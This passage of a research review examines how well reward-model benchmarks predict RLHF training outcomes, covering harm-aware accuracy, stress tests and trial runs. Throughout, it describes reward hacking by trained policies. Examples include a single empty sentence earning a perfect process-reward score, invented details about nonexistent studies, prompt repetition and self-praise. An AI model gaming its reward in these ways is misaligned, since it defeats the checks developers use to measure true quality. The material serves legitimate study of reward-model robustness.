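A test can also have suitable responses but the wrong prompts. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy in each RewardBench category with the drop ratio in every category. For best-of-n, matching the category made a large difference in mathematics, where the drop ratio had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts and 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy in other categories. The matching category also had the highest correlation for code, at 0.72.

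PPO didn't follow this pattern. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the PPO outcome in mathematics, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO. A mathematics benchmark may therefore be reasonable for choosing a reward model to select solutions, but poor for predicting how training on mixed prompts will affect mathematics performance.

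GPT-4o also reworded some of the test prompts or replaced them with new ones in the same category. Rewording had less effect on predictions for best-of-n, but the Spearman correlation for PPO kept falling as more prompts were reworded. Since the main experiments measured accuracy and outcomes on the same prompts, a developer using a public benchmark would probably see lower correlations.

The same concern applies to Kim and colleagues' mathematics results, because their 16 tests, γ and the PPO evaluation all use MATH500. Malik and colleagues argue more generally that if a benchmark reuses prompts from downstream tests, researchers have to rule out contamination before claiming that it predicts performance on those tests.

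### What RewardBench 2 adopted

RewardBench 2 follows several of these ideas. It usually presents one correct response among four, the same design that had an r² of 0.92 with γ. Its responses come from 20 models and some human writers. Malik and colleagues also checked that none of the prompts overlap with 20 widely used downstream tests.

The benchmark removes style cues better in some domains than in others. In mathematics and precise instruction following, the correct and incorrect responses are both ordinary model outputs. In the focus domain, the incorrect responses answer a slightly altered prompt, so they are off-topic in a fairly uniform way. Leading reward models score above 90% in the focus domain but mostly below 60% on precise instruction following, so focus scores now provide little information about which of these models is better.

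Only the Ties domain has several correct responses per prompt, and the other domains are scored by accuracy, not a pairwise average. The benchmark therefore resembles the designs that best predict best-of-n results, and it did predict those far better than it predicted PPO results. Switching to a pairwise average might help a little, but it wouldn't have fixed the largest errors, which came from reward models of a different lineage from the policy. Kim and colleagues saw no clear lineage effect, since a Qwen reward model gave their Mistral policy its best PPO result. But a test that doesn't take the policy into account can't detect a mismatch between the policy and the reward model, however well chosen the responses are.

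## Can an evaluation take account of the policy being trained?

An evaluation can take account of the policy by comparing a reward model's scores with the average score of the policy's own responses. Shang and colleagues based one such measure, called harm-aware accuracy, on a theory of which reward errors matter in policy gradient training. It predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did for two of their four policies and about equally well for the other two. In the same experiment, the best reward model for one policy badly damaged two others, so no single ranking of reward models could have been correct for all four policies.

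### Which responses gain probability

Consider one prompt and the simple policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible response. A higher logit means a higher probability. With V as the policy's current average reward, each logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage:

π(y) · [r(y) − V].

A response's logit therefore rises only if its reward exceeds the current average, V. V never falls in this idealized training, so a response that starts below average stays below average. The factor π(y) makes the logits of common responses move faster than those of rare ones.

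A response with a rising logit can still lose probability if other logits rise faster. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. With the starting probabilities in the table, the average reward is exactly 0. The last two columns show how fast each probability initially changes, as a percentage of its starting value per unit of training time.

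| Response | Starting probability | Change with correct rewards | Change if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | −8.5% | +12.2% |
| Mediocre | 50% | +26.5% | −2.3% |
| Each bad one | 15% | −28.5% | +1.2% |

With correct rewards, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's, because the mediocre response is ten times as common. The best response therefore loses probability at first. In a numerical solution, its probability falls below 0.1% before it recovers, and the policy's average reward stays near 0.8 for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the best response reaches a probability of 90% after about 15 units of time.

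The wrong score helps only if training lasts long enough. At the start, correct rewards raise the gold reward by 0.23 per unit of time, while the wrong score lowers it slightly. The policy trained on the wrong score takes about 12 units to catch up with the one trained on correct rewards, so a developer who stopped after five units would conclude that the error was harmful.

Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If p is the best response's initial probability, reaching nearly optimal performance takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) with correct rewards, but at most order 1/p when the mediocre response gets the lowest score. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but their guaranteed ratio grows by a factor of only 1.7 when the best response becomes 1,000 times rarer.

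The theory covers one prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy. The result also depends on how similar the policy's internal representations of the mediocre and best responses are. If they are very similar, learning the mediocre response also raises the probability of the best one, and the policy may even need the mediocre response's reward to reach the best one.

### Harmful, harmless and beneficial errors

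The theory sorts reward errors by their effect on training. In these examples, the policy's average reward is 0 and the best answer is worth 1.

| Effect | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (hacking) | A wrong answer worth −1 scores 1, while the best answer scores 0.9 | Training can end with the policy giving the wrong answer |
| Harmful (stalling) | A common wrong answer worth −1 scores 0.8, while the rare best answer scores 1 | The policy settles on the wrong answer and takes a long time to leave it |
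| Harmless (below average) | Two bad answers worth −0.5 and −0.9 swap scores | Both usually lose probability anyway |
| Harmless (improbable) | An answer that the policy gives once in a trillion attempts scores 1 instead of −1 | It has almost no effect in a short run |
| Beneficial | A common answer worth 0.8 scores −1 | The policy avoids settling on it and finds the best answer sooner |

Ranking accuracy can penalize a minor error and miss a more harmful one. The stalling error would not lower accuracy on a pair that compares the wrong answer with the best one, because the best one still scores higher. Swapping the two bad answers would count as a mistake, although it makes almost no difference to training.

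A verifier that gives partial credit can also stall learning. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When meeting each constraint earned half a point, the policy learned only the easier one. When only responses that met both constraints earned a reward, the policy learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Both schemes worked when the constraints were about equally easy at the start. For another pair of constraints, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

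### Rare exploits and the length of training

The claim that errors on improbable responses are harmless rests on a theorem about training up to a fixed time T. It does not contradict the earlier example, in which a one-in-1,000 exploit took over most of the output, because that example describes the optimal policy, which training approaches only if it continues long enough.

Suppose the proxy and gold rewards differ only on a certain set of responses. The theorem says that training on either reward gives nearly the same policy up to time T, with no event differing in probability by more than ε, if the initial probability of the whole set is at most

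2ε / [Δ · exp(10B²T)].

Δ is the largest reward error and B is the size of the largest vector that the policy uses to represent a response, which is 1 in the five-response example. With ε = 1% and Δ = 2, the limit is:

| Training time T | Highest total probability of the misjudged responses |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Each additional unit of time lowers the limit by a factor of about 22,000. For a one-in-1,000 exploit, the guarantee holds only until T = 0.23, far short of the 15 units that the best response needed in the example above.

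A rare exploit would spread much more slowly than the guarantee's limit suggests. Under the logit formula, an exploit with a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of 1 would need on the order of 1,000 units to become dominant. But its growth speeds up as it becomes more common, so a run that looks safe for a long time can then deteriorate quickly.

Real language models are also less protected than this policy with separate logits, because rewarding one response makes similar ones more likely too. The relevant probability is therefore the total for a whole family of similar exploits. Responses that open with an unjustified refusal might form one such family, even if the policy would almost never write any particular one.

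### Harm-aware accuracy

A developer usually can't tell which errors are harmful without knowing the gold reward. But one harmless type is easy to recognize, since it requires only that the rejected responses score below the policy's average. Harm-aware accuracy ignores those errors. In the notation used earlier for ranking accuracy,

harm-aware accuracy = (number of examples in S with r(x, y_k⁻) < max{r(x, y⁺), V̄(x)} for every k) / |S|.

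V̄(x) is the reward model's average score for responses that the policy writes to prompt x, which Shang and colleagues estimated from ten samples.

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 0.4 and the rejected response 0.9. Ordinary accuracy counts this ranking as an error. If the policy's responses average 1.5, harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct, because the rejected response is below average and should lose probability. For a weaker policy whose responses average 0.5, both measures count it as an error. The same reward model's harm-aware accuracy can therefore differ between policies.

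Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy, and it can be high because of a flaw in the reward model. A reward model that overrates the policy's own style would place most of the benchmark's responses below V̄(x), and almost none of its errors would then lower its score.

A weighted variant reflects the theorem about improbable responses. For each response in a pair, it takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities under the policy, then weights the pair by the product of the two means. A pair with means of 0.6 and 0.5 gets five times the weight of a pair with means of 0.3 and 0.2.

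Adjusting for length avoids penalizing long responses, but it also removes most of the difference in probability that the theorem is about. For example, if two 300-token responses have typical token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the first is 2³⁰⁰ times as likely as the second but gets only twice the weight after the adjustment.

The extra computation is small compared with training. Sampling ten responses to each of 500 test prompts gives 5,000 responses per policy, and all the reward models can score the same responses. Each training run in the experiment sampled about 78,000 responses and updated the policy. The weighted variant also needs the policy's probabilities for the test responses.

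### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues tested these measures with 13 reward models, most with published RewardBench 2 scores, which ranged from 30.6 to 84.1. They used each reward model to train four small policies with RLOO on about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. They trained each policy three times with each reward model, making two passes through the prompts per run and using a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01. They rescaled the rewards in every batch to the same mean and standard deviation so that a reward model could not gain an advantage from larger scores.

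ArmoRM served as the gold reward and also relabeled the test pairs. This setup favors accuracy as a predictor, because the test has no labeling errors relative to the gold reward and its prompts come from those used in training.

The table shows Spearman correlations between each measure and the policy's gain in gold reward, calculated from the paper's published results:

| Policy | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Weighted harm-aware accuracy |
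|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.19 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The paper reports that all these correlations are below 0.4, and rounding in the published gains probably explains the 0.41. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so none of these is significant.

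Harm-aware accuracy did better for the two Llama policies but made almost no difference for the other two. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the adjustment changed the result on at most two of the 500 prompts for any reward model. This policy had no instruction training, and its initial responses apparently scored so low that hardly any rejected response fell below their average. Weighting helped in some cases and hurt in others.

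A developer cares most about the reward model that a measure would select. The next table shows regret, the percentage of the best available gain that the developer would lose by choosing the top-scoring reward model. The last column gives the average regret from choosing at random.

| Policy | Top by accuracy | Top by harm-aware accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7% | 0% | 24.8% |
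| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.7% | 0% | 53.5% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16.0% | 22.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3.1% | 3.1% | 14.0% |

Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had the highest ordinary accuracy for every policy. Selecting by harm-aware accuracy replaced it with GRM-Llama3.2-3B for every policy except Qwen, where the choice stayed the same. GRM was the best choice for both Llama policies but one of the worst for OLMo. Its lead in harm-aware accuracy was between one and four prompts out of 500, so another sample of prompts could easily have reversed it.

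### The reward model that was both best and worst

InternLM2-1.8B produced the largest gain in gold reward of all 13 reward models for OLMo-2-1B-SFT (0.281) and the smallest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (0.220). It lowered the gold reward of the other two policies, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945 and Qwen3-1.7B-Base by 0.969, while every other reward model improved both.

A GPT judge also found declines, so they were not just a quirk of ArmoRM. It preferred the trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct policy to its untrained version in only 0.9% of comparisons, and the trained Qwen policy to its untrained version in 19.1%. The published results don't include the proxy reward, which would be needed to confirm that the policies exploited the reward model. But slow learning doesn't easily explain such large losses.

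Neither form of accuracy predicted the collapse. InternLM2-1.8B had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8%, and its harm-aware accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was 85.0%. The four reward models with lower harm-aware accuracy all improved that policy. Test pairs written in advance may not include the responses that caused the collapse.

Correlation and regret also hide the problem. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so a policy that collapses counts the same as one that finishes last by a small margin. Regret depends only on the reward model that the developer selects. A measure could therefore do well on both and still give a high score to a reward model that makes the policy collapse.

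### How the result changes with the test and the gold reward

Shang and colleagues repeated the analysis under other conditions. Gains on held-out prompts were nearly the same as on the training prompts. The other changes had larger effects, shown here for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as Spearman correlations calculated from the published results:

| Change from the main experiment | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
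|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| Test pairs from RewardBench 2 | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| Training and test prompts from WildChat | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| GPT win rates instead of gold reward | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold reward | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Harm-aware accuracy did better in every row. For the other three policies, however, it hardly changed the correlation with GPT win rates.

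The last row shows that the ceiling of 0.4 is specific to ArmoRM. With a Skywork model as the gold reward, both measures predicted the outcome well. Five of the 13 reward models belong to the same Skywork family, and they produced the five largest gains, whereas under ArmoRM they ranked fifth to ninth. As with the generative judges, the high correlation may therefore reflect resemblance to the gold judge.

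In the RewardBench 2 row, accuracy correlated negatively with the gains for three of the four policies, most strongly for OLMo (−0.89). This appears to conflict with Malik and colleagues, who describe their benchmark as highly correlated with downstream performance. But Shang and colleagues left out the Ties section and had ArmoRM relabel the remaining items, so their scores are not the official ones.

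The official scores were no better a guide. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score of the 13 reward models (84.1) but ranked between tenth and twelfth for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest score (30.6) but ranked second or third for three of the four policies.

Malik and colleagues found the strongest positive correlation for best-of-n, and their PPO correlation also turned negative when they excluded reward models with flipped preferences. The high scorers did poorly here partly because of the choice of ArmoRM as the gold reward, since RM-Gemma-2B fell to twelfth place when a Skywork model was the judge. But that choice alone can't explain RM-Gemma-2B's success, because it also had the highest GPT win rate for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

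### Measures based on the policy's own responses

Reward variance is the easiest policy-dependent measure to compute because it needs only sampled responses and no labels. Low variance can indicate that a policy will learn slowly at first, but the example with five responses shows that higher initial variance doesn't always lead to the best response sooner. The correct rewards have a variance of 0.82 under the initial policy. Scoring the mediocre response at −1 reduces the variance to 0.19, yet the policy reaches the best response far sooner. The correct rewards lose their variance during training as the policy concentrates on the mediocre response, and a measurement at the start can't detect this.

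Another approach is to look only at the highest-scoring responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward by comparing a policy's responses before and after training. To check the result, they take the 10% of responses that each reward scores highest and measure the overlap. They argue that policies exploit errors in this range and that correlations over all responses can miss them.

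This measure is more sensitive than ranking accuracy to the one-in-1,000 exploit. Among 1,000 responses, the exploit would take one of the top 100 places and lower the overlap to 99%, whereas ranking accuracy would fall only to 99.8%. A one-point drop is still easy to miss, and computing the overlap requires gold scores for a large sample of responses.

Beigi and colleagues trained a policy on each of five reconstructed rewards, whose overlap with the originals ranged from 88.9% to 93.2%, and compared it with the policy trained on the original reward. Greater overlap went with a closer match between the policies, but ranking the five rewards by ordinary accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by overlap. The experiment therefore doesn't show that overlap predicts training results better than accuracy does.

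*Chasing the Tail* (2025) also measures accuracy separately for high-reward responses. It tests rubric-based graders on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B, which represent the high-reward region, and on pairs from the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base. Improving the rubrics with examples of very good responses raised accuracy on the high-reward pairs from 40.3% to as much as 49.2%, and the policies trained with those rubrics improved in a similar pattern. This links accuracy on high-reward responses to training results, but only for a few versions of one kind of grader.

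*Whether or Where?* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-n. It measures how well a reward model's highest scores match the actual quality of those responses, and treats a negative value as a sign of hacking. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B had a value of +0.130 on programs written by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs written by Claude 3 Haiku for the same tasks. By n = 32, performance had fallen from its peak by 0.011 for Llama and 0.178 for Claude. A developer who had tested Eurus only on Llama's programs would have missed the larger drop. The paper's outcomes come from best-of-n selection, so they don't show whether the measure would predict the results of policy gradient training.

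All these measures can use the initial policy, but training changes the policy's responses. Raychev and colleagues suggest this change as a possible reason why their more accurate judges usually trained worse policies.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures reward quality throughout training. The paper trains Qwen3-1.7B on questions with known answers and records whether each of the 25,600 responses in a run was correct. Its reward had an expected calibration error of 0.074 on these responses, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. Over all 100 steps, the average reward underestimated the policy's true accuracy by 0.04 to 0.06.

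This measures the proxy–gold gap directly, and it showed no reward hacking. The better reward only partly translated into a better policy, because the eight responses to a prompt were either all correct or all wrong in 57% of cases, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from those prompts. The method also requires a training run, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop but not to choose a reward model before training begins.

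### One ranking for every policy

A public leaderboard gives each reward model a single rank. That rank can guide training only if different policies benefit from the same reward models. The table shows how far this holds, using the gains reported by Shang and colleagues. Each value is the Spearman correlation between the rankings of the 13 reward models by gain for two policies.

| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | OLMo-2-1B-SFT | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
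|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | – | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | – | – | −0.23 |

The two Llama policies give mostly similar rankings of the reward models, so a result from one would be a reasonable guide to the other. The rankings for OLMo and Qwen tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.23, so no single ranking could have a correlation above about 0.62 with both. Choosing better test pairs can't raise this limit, because it comes from the training results.

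Benchmark papers often check their scores against only one policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, uses one small policy for both best-of-n and PPO. The paper argues that, because the policy stays fixed, the results directly reflect the reward models' ability. Keeping the policy fixed makes the comparison fair for that policy, but the reward models might rank differently with another policy. The lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found is one reason to expect this.

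A leaderboard could instead publish separate rankings for several common policies, or let developers submit samples from their own policies. Either option would require more computation, since every reward model would have to score new responses for each policy. The scores would also go out of date whenever the policy changed, and a developer with an unreleased policy would still have to run the test privately.

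## Do stress tests and short training runs reveal what accuracy misses?

Stress tests reveal errors that accuracy misses, but a reward model that passes one can still fail in training. One reward model withstood an automated attack, yet within 100 training steps a policy had learned to get a perfect score from it with a single empty sentence. Short training runs are a more direct test, but they can miss reward hacking that begins late, and their results depend on the training settings and on how the developer measures true quality.

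### Rewording the test

The easiest stress tests to run change the text of a benchmark item in a way that should not affect which response is better, then check whether the reward model still prefers the same response. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench pairs and measured the drop in accuracy for ten top-ranked reward models. Some of the changes resemble real use, such as paraphrases and typos, while others are artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a response.

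Accuracy fell for both small and large reward models, in many cases to below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the wrong one. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the high score came from the format. Among the seven reward models that output a score instead of a written verdict, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes to the pairs.

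To find out whether stability helps in practice, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. If s is the rating in the training data, the loss is

[r(x, y) − s]² + α[r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)]².

They mostly used α = 10, and compared the result with a standard reward model, which has no second term.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original pairs | Stable, original pairs | Standard, changed pairs | Stable, changed pairs |
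|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model did better in every section of the original RewardBench, but the stable one did better on the changed pairs in three of the four. Wu and colleagues then used both models for best-of-64 sampling and for fine-tuning a policy on the selected responses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as judge, favored the stable model's outputs in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%, so a developer who relied on RewardBench would have chosen the worse model.

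These experiments don't show whether stability prevents reward hacking, because no policy could adapt to the reward model over many updates. They also compare too few reward models to establish that a smaller drop in accuracy predicts a better policy. Some of the changes affect only the prompt, which the policy doesn't control and so can't exploit.

### Testing for a specific fault

A developer can also check whether a reward model prefers responses with a particular fault. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) did this with two small reward models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.2. They gave the Qwen model less training data so that both had 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. They then used each reward model to train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy with RLOO.

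The researchers asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. An honest response to the second kind says that the policy can't verify the item.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
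| Llama | None | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Two reward models with the same accuracy produced opposite failures. Policies trained with the Qwen reward model invented details nearly every time, while those trained with the Llama reward model mostly explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

Scoring the untrained policies' responses would have predicted the first failure but perhaps not the second. On those responses, the Qwen reward model already scored invented details about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model scored the two equally on the untrained Qwen policy's responses, and favored that policy's evasive answers only after training.

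A reward model's failure to detect a flaw does not always lead to reward hacking. Both reward models gave about the same score to a response whether or not it adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested, yet training hardly changed how often the policies did this. Training is more likely to make a flaw more common if the reward model gives flawed responses higher scores than if it merely fails to penalize them.

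### Searching for responses that fool the reward model

Rewording and targeted questions test only for faults that someone anticipated. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) relies less on guesswork because it picks the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. But it picks them from existing responses, which may not include the exploits a policy would discover.

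Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a policy to write the test responses. If r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from a second reward model, the attacking policy earned

r₁(x, y) − λ·r₂(x, y)

whenever r₁ was above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt. Otherwise it received a large penalty. With λ between 8 and 12, the policy mostly looked for responses that the second model rated very low and the first still rated above average.

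The search succeeded against three reward models that were then among the best on RewardBench. Human annotators agreed that the attacking response was worse than an ordinary one in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored responses without punctuation too highly.

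The success rate of such an attack may not predict hacking well, because ordinary training may never reach the same exploits. Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies on each reward model's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. People judged only 18% to 24% of the resulting responses to be successful attacks. In a similar test with a gold reward model, many responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

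The exploits were more useful as training data. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs with an exploit as the rejected response, retrained the reward model and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer found exploits. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one.

The new reward model scored only slightly higher than the conventional one on RewardBench (84.0 versus 83.3). It also raised the policy's peak quality only slightly, as measured by a gold reward model. Its main benefit was a smaller decline in quality after the peak. A developer who looked only at accuracy or peak quality would have missed most of the gain in robustness.

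The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as conventional training. It can also miss poor responses that both reward models overrate, because the attacking policy gets little or no reward for producing them.

### Three tests of process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The tests involved rewording solutions, searching for tokens that raise the score, and training a policy. The models were Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in both its 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork models estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer, so the reward was the score of the last step. The Qwen model looks for mistakes, so the reward was the lowest score of any step.

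Both 7-billion-parameter models passed the rewording test, with average score changes of at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They detected errors less reliably. Adding a false assumption to a solution lowered the average score by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork.

For the token search, the researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and used gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the solutions' scores. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 problems with GRPO, using only the process reward model's score as the reward.

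| Measurement | Skywork-1.5B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flawed solutions | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Score with 100 optimized tokens | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Reward during GRPO | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | 1.0 within 100 steps |
| True accuracy during GRPO | At most 3–4% | Fell to 0% |

The token search correctly identified Skywork-1.5B as easy to exploit, but it made the Qwen model look robust. When a policy was trained against the Qwen model, it answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no mistake, so its lowest step score was perfect. The search could not have found this exploit because it only added tokens to flawed solutions, whose bad steps still counted toward the score, while the policy could leave those steps out.

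When trained with the Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. They attribute the drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain from training, to style.

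The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The 43% is also approximate, because the researchers did not reword the untrained policy's solutions for comparison. Still, the drop is far larger than the average change of 0.02 that rewording ordinary solutions produced for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. A reward model can apparently be stable when ordinary solutions are reworded but sensitive to style in solutions that a policy has learned to write.

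The training setup made hacking especially likely. A policy that solves about one AIME problem in 30 has little chance of earning reward by solving problems correctly, and the training set was small and narrow. The experiment shows that both reward models have serious exploits, but a stronger policy trained on easier problems might have improved before finding them, or might not have found them at all.

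### Did the benchmarks give any warning?

Published benchmark scores for these models give only a partial warning. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports 36.4 out of 100 for Skywork-1.5B and 42.1 for Skywork-7B. The 7B model also resisted the token search much better, scoring only 0.35 after 100 optimized tokens. But Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy with the 7B model, so we don't know whether it would have resisted hacking.

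*PRMBench* (2025), which also tests whether models can find faulty steps, ranks the two models used in training differently by category. The Qwen model scored below Skywork-1.5B in one category (49.0 against 52.0) and well above it in another (55.1 against 35.8). In these categories, the Qwen model accepted 98% and 96% of the sound steps but caught only 3.5% and 16% of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy was still 85% and 74% because most steps were sound. A model this lenient seems a risky source of reward, although the policy's empty sentence was a different problem from a faulty step.

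Best-of-n tests also failed to reveal this weakness. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the same Qwen model ranked second of 14 at selecting correct answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), its developers also had it choose among eight solutions. The candidates in such tests are normally real attempts at the problem, so the reward model rarely has to score a response that doesn't attempt it.

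### Choosing a reward model by training with it

Bukharin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness was to see how long a policy can train on it before reward hacking appears. A developer can do this by briefly training the same policy with each candidate reward model and tracking quality with an independent measure.

Some researchers already choose reward models this way. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared judges that read a verdict directly from a language model's internal activations. The paper measured each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses, using macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. It then used each judge to train a policy on science questions with GRPO.

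| Size of judge | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The judge with the best static score trained the worst policy, though that policy still scored much higher than the untrained one (0.232). This is probably because the larger judges gave nearly identical rewards to different responses, which would mean the policy learned slowly rather than hacked the reward. A trial run should record both the proxy reward and the independent measure to distinguish slow learning from reward hacking.

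Trial runs take a lot of compute. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs with policies of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which took about 9,000 GPU hours, or 28 per run. At that rate, testing ten reward models with five runs each would take 1,400 GPU hours, and larger policies would need more. Measuring γ also takes a lot of compute, though it requires no training.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends a less compute-intensive option, testing how well a reward model picks the best of the policy's own samples. This is a sensible first filter, but it has the same limitation as other best-of-n tests.

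One trial run per candidate may not be enough. Deng and colleagues trained policies on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of the responses exploited one. The timing varied considerably between runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to predict the median time in five others, the prediction was off by 24% on average. They also ranked eight training setups by how soon they reached this point, and the rankings from the two sets of runs had a Spearman correlation of 0.67.

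Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from completed runs how each batch of responses changes the policy's behavior. After learning from ten runs with the smaller policy, it predicted when hacking would take over in the larger policy, with an error of 11% and a rank correlation of 0.85. This could reduce the compute needed for trial runs. But the simulator needs examples of hacking that a detector has identified, so it can't reveal an unknown exploit. The experiments also tested loopholes in coding tasks, not errors in learned reward models.

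### When a short run is too short

Hacking can begin long after a policy starts to improve. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the gain in gold reward at step 50 was only 7% smaller than the gain in proxy reward, so a trial that stopped there would have made the reward model look almost perfect. By step 600, the gold gain was 39% smaller. The gold reward had stopped rising at step 370, so most of the later proxy gain was not real.

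Some exploits also take longer to appear. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies tended to exploit biases toward a certain tone or choice of words early, and later learned to praise their own answers. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge would have passed a 300-step trial, because the gold rating of its policy began a long decline only after step 320.

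A short training run also favors reward models that improve the policy quickly, such as the inaccurate ones that initially led in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

Longer runs aren't always more informative, however. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) extended training on easy coding problems from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change in the rate of hacking. No fixed number of steps suits every case, but plotting the proxy reward against the independent measure over training can help a developer decide when to stop. If only the proxy reward is still rising, the run has already revealed a problem, but if both are rising, hacking may still appear later.

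### Matching the training settings

A trial run tests a reward model together with a particular policy and training settings. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, hacking became dominant sooner when the policy sampled more responses per prompt, and moving from easy to hard problems made hacking worse. The policy that hacked more often before training was not always the first to be dominated by hacking.

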